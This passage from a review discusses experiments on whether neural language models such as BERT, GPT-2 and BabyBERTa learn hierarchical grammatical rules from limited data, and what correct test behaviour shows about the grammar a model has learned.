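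BERT might already have known which questions are acceptable in English, so Warstadt and Bowman invented a rule that no speaker uses. The classifier had to classify sentences by whether the verb in the embedded clause was in the past tense, and in training that verb always came first. The median classifier still got over 99% of the test pairs right. On reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the median was over 92%.

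The exception was "any", which normally needs a negative word in the right structural position. "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs" is unacceptable because "won't" is inside the relative clause. The median classifier got almost none of these pairs right. This may be a poor test of hierarchy, because people also tend to accept such sentences at first. In addition, the pattern that some classifiers had learned can be described either linearly ("any" is near the end) or structurally ("any" is in the main clause).

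The design can rule out a particular linear rule, but there are always others. A model judging finished questions could look for "who" next to an auxiliary, as in "who is going", and reject "who going" without representing clauses. In 2008, Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues showed that a bigram model can choose the right question in many pairs made from templates. Warstadt and Bowman blocked this shortcut by adding sentences such as "Has the man who went seen the cat?" They acknowledge that they can't exclude every alternative. If an unknown surface rule had a one-in-four chance of matching the hierarchical answers in each experiment, it would match them in at least three out of four experiments about 5% of the time. The one-in-four figure is a guess, so the 5% is only a rough guide.

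### Natural text on a child's scale

BERT's training text surely contained many sentences that contradict the linear rules, so we can infer little from its preference about learners with less evidence against those rules. Two 2026 experiments removed such sentences from natural text.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small GPT-2 models on two English Wikipedia corpora, one after the other, each with 50 million tokens. They deleted every sentence that had another noun phrase between the subject and its verb or that had deeply nested clauses. On test pairs built around attractors, the models got 56.0% right, barely better than guessing. When half the sentences in the first corpus contained the missing evidence, the score rose to 61.5%.

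They also put the evidence into another language. Training on German, Russian or Japanese with the evidence, and then on English without it, raised the English score by 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. Even between two English corpora, the benefit disappeared when they gave the second corpus its own word codes, so that it shared none with the first. The models' learning from the evidence was tied to particular words more than one would expect of a general rule about structure.

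Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, used training data closer to what children hear. They trained transformers, LSTMs and n-gram models on 10 to 100 million words. In the training sets of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They tested the models on four rules for which children are supposed to get almost no direct evidence. One is question formation, where fewer than 0.1% of the sentences addressed to children show which rule is correct. Another is the rule that allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

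The neural networks scored above chance after 10 million words, which is evidence against the claim that such rules can be learned only with innate syntax. But they gained less from additional text than children seem to. Yang and colleagues also built three kinds of learning bias into the models, two of them specific to language. These biases improved scores on syntax in general but did not consistently help with the four rules. The tests for children and models differ too much to compare their scores directly.

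### Is correct behaviour enough?

On one view, a network that passes every test of this kind knows the grammar, because knowing a grammar just means getting well-chosen contrasts right. Linguists likewise infer a speaker's grammar from the speaker's judgements, without first examining the mechanism that produces them. Li and Kim cite Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald for the more modest claim that language models capture non-trivial aspects of grammar, since they give unseen grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones.

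In 2022 Warstadt and Bowman argued that we learn more from a model's successes than from its failures, because a single model that learns a rule with no advantage over a child proves that the rule can be learned that way. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) similarly describes the evidence needed as a learner that comes to respect linguistic constraints despite having only general-purpose biases.

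Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that the strength of this proof depends on the quality of the test. They took 2,391 minimal pairs from the sentences of *Linguistic Inquiry* and Adger's textbook that Sprouse and colleagues had checked with speakers. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, did about as well on them as BabyBERTa. By the same argument, the trigram model would be just as good a model of a child. They also compared scores across eight sentences with the same structure but different words. People's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55, so the models' scores depended more on the choice of words. But the trigram model's raw log-probabilities varied by only 0.33, so consistent scores across such sentences don't prove that a model has learned grammar either.

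Li and Kim report an objection from Roni Katzir. Because ungrammatical sentences are rare, a model trained to predict text may be tracking what is likely rather than what is grammatical. In his examples, a model gives an ungrammatical continuation a higher probability than a grammatical one. Hu and colleagues' account of minimal pairs offers an answer, since it predicts such cases whenever the two sentences carry different messages. The examples also don't rule out that the model represents grammaticality separately from likelihood, and Li and Kim's probes suggest that it may.

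A network's answers also don't show how it produces them. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test questions, and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that carry information between words. One selection of heads left a network that always followed the hierarchical rule, and another left one that always followed the linear rule and was still perfect on ordinary sentences. They could find both selections until the end of training, even as the whole network came closer to the hierarchical rule. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so the selection alone did not create the rules. It is hard to say which grammar such a network has learned. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a selection that followed the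 linear rule.

Lappin makes a related point about large models that outperform people on nested agreement. People lose track of a subject as more nouns come before its verb, while a transformer can directly access every earlier word. He concludes that people and transformers represent language differently. A defender of the behavioural view can accept that they process language differently but deny that this matters, since linguists attribute people's trouble with nested clauses to memory rather than grammar.

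The hardest demand on a network as a theory of grammar is to account for the kinds of languages people don't speak. Chomsky observed that human languages generally lack linear rules, such as "move the first auxiliary", and Warstadt and Bowman accept that networks with human-like biases should have trouble learning some of them. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training networks on data that unambiguously followed linear rules. Their tree network, the only one with a consistent hierarchical preference, learned these rules as easily as those found in human languages. It moved the first auxiliary with 100% accuracy and made verbs agree with the nearest noun with 99% accuracy.

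A preference might still be enough to explain the gap. If some community did form questions by moving the first auxiliary, its children would rarely hear a question that showed it. Learners who assumed the hierarchical rule would get those rare cases "wrong", and the linear rule would die out within a few generations. But this explanation works only if the preference is strong, like that of the tree network with correct parses. The GPT-2 models of Yamaguchi and colleagues, which learned from natural text without the decisive sentences, barely had any preference.
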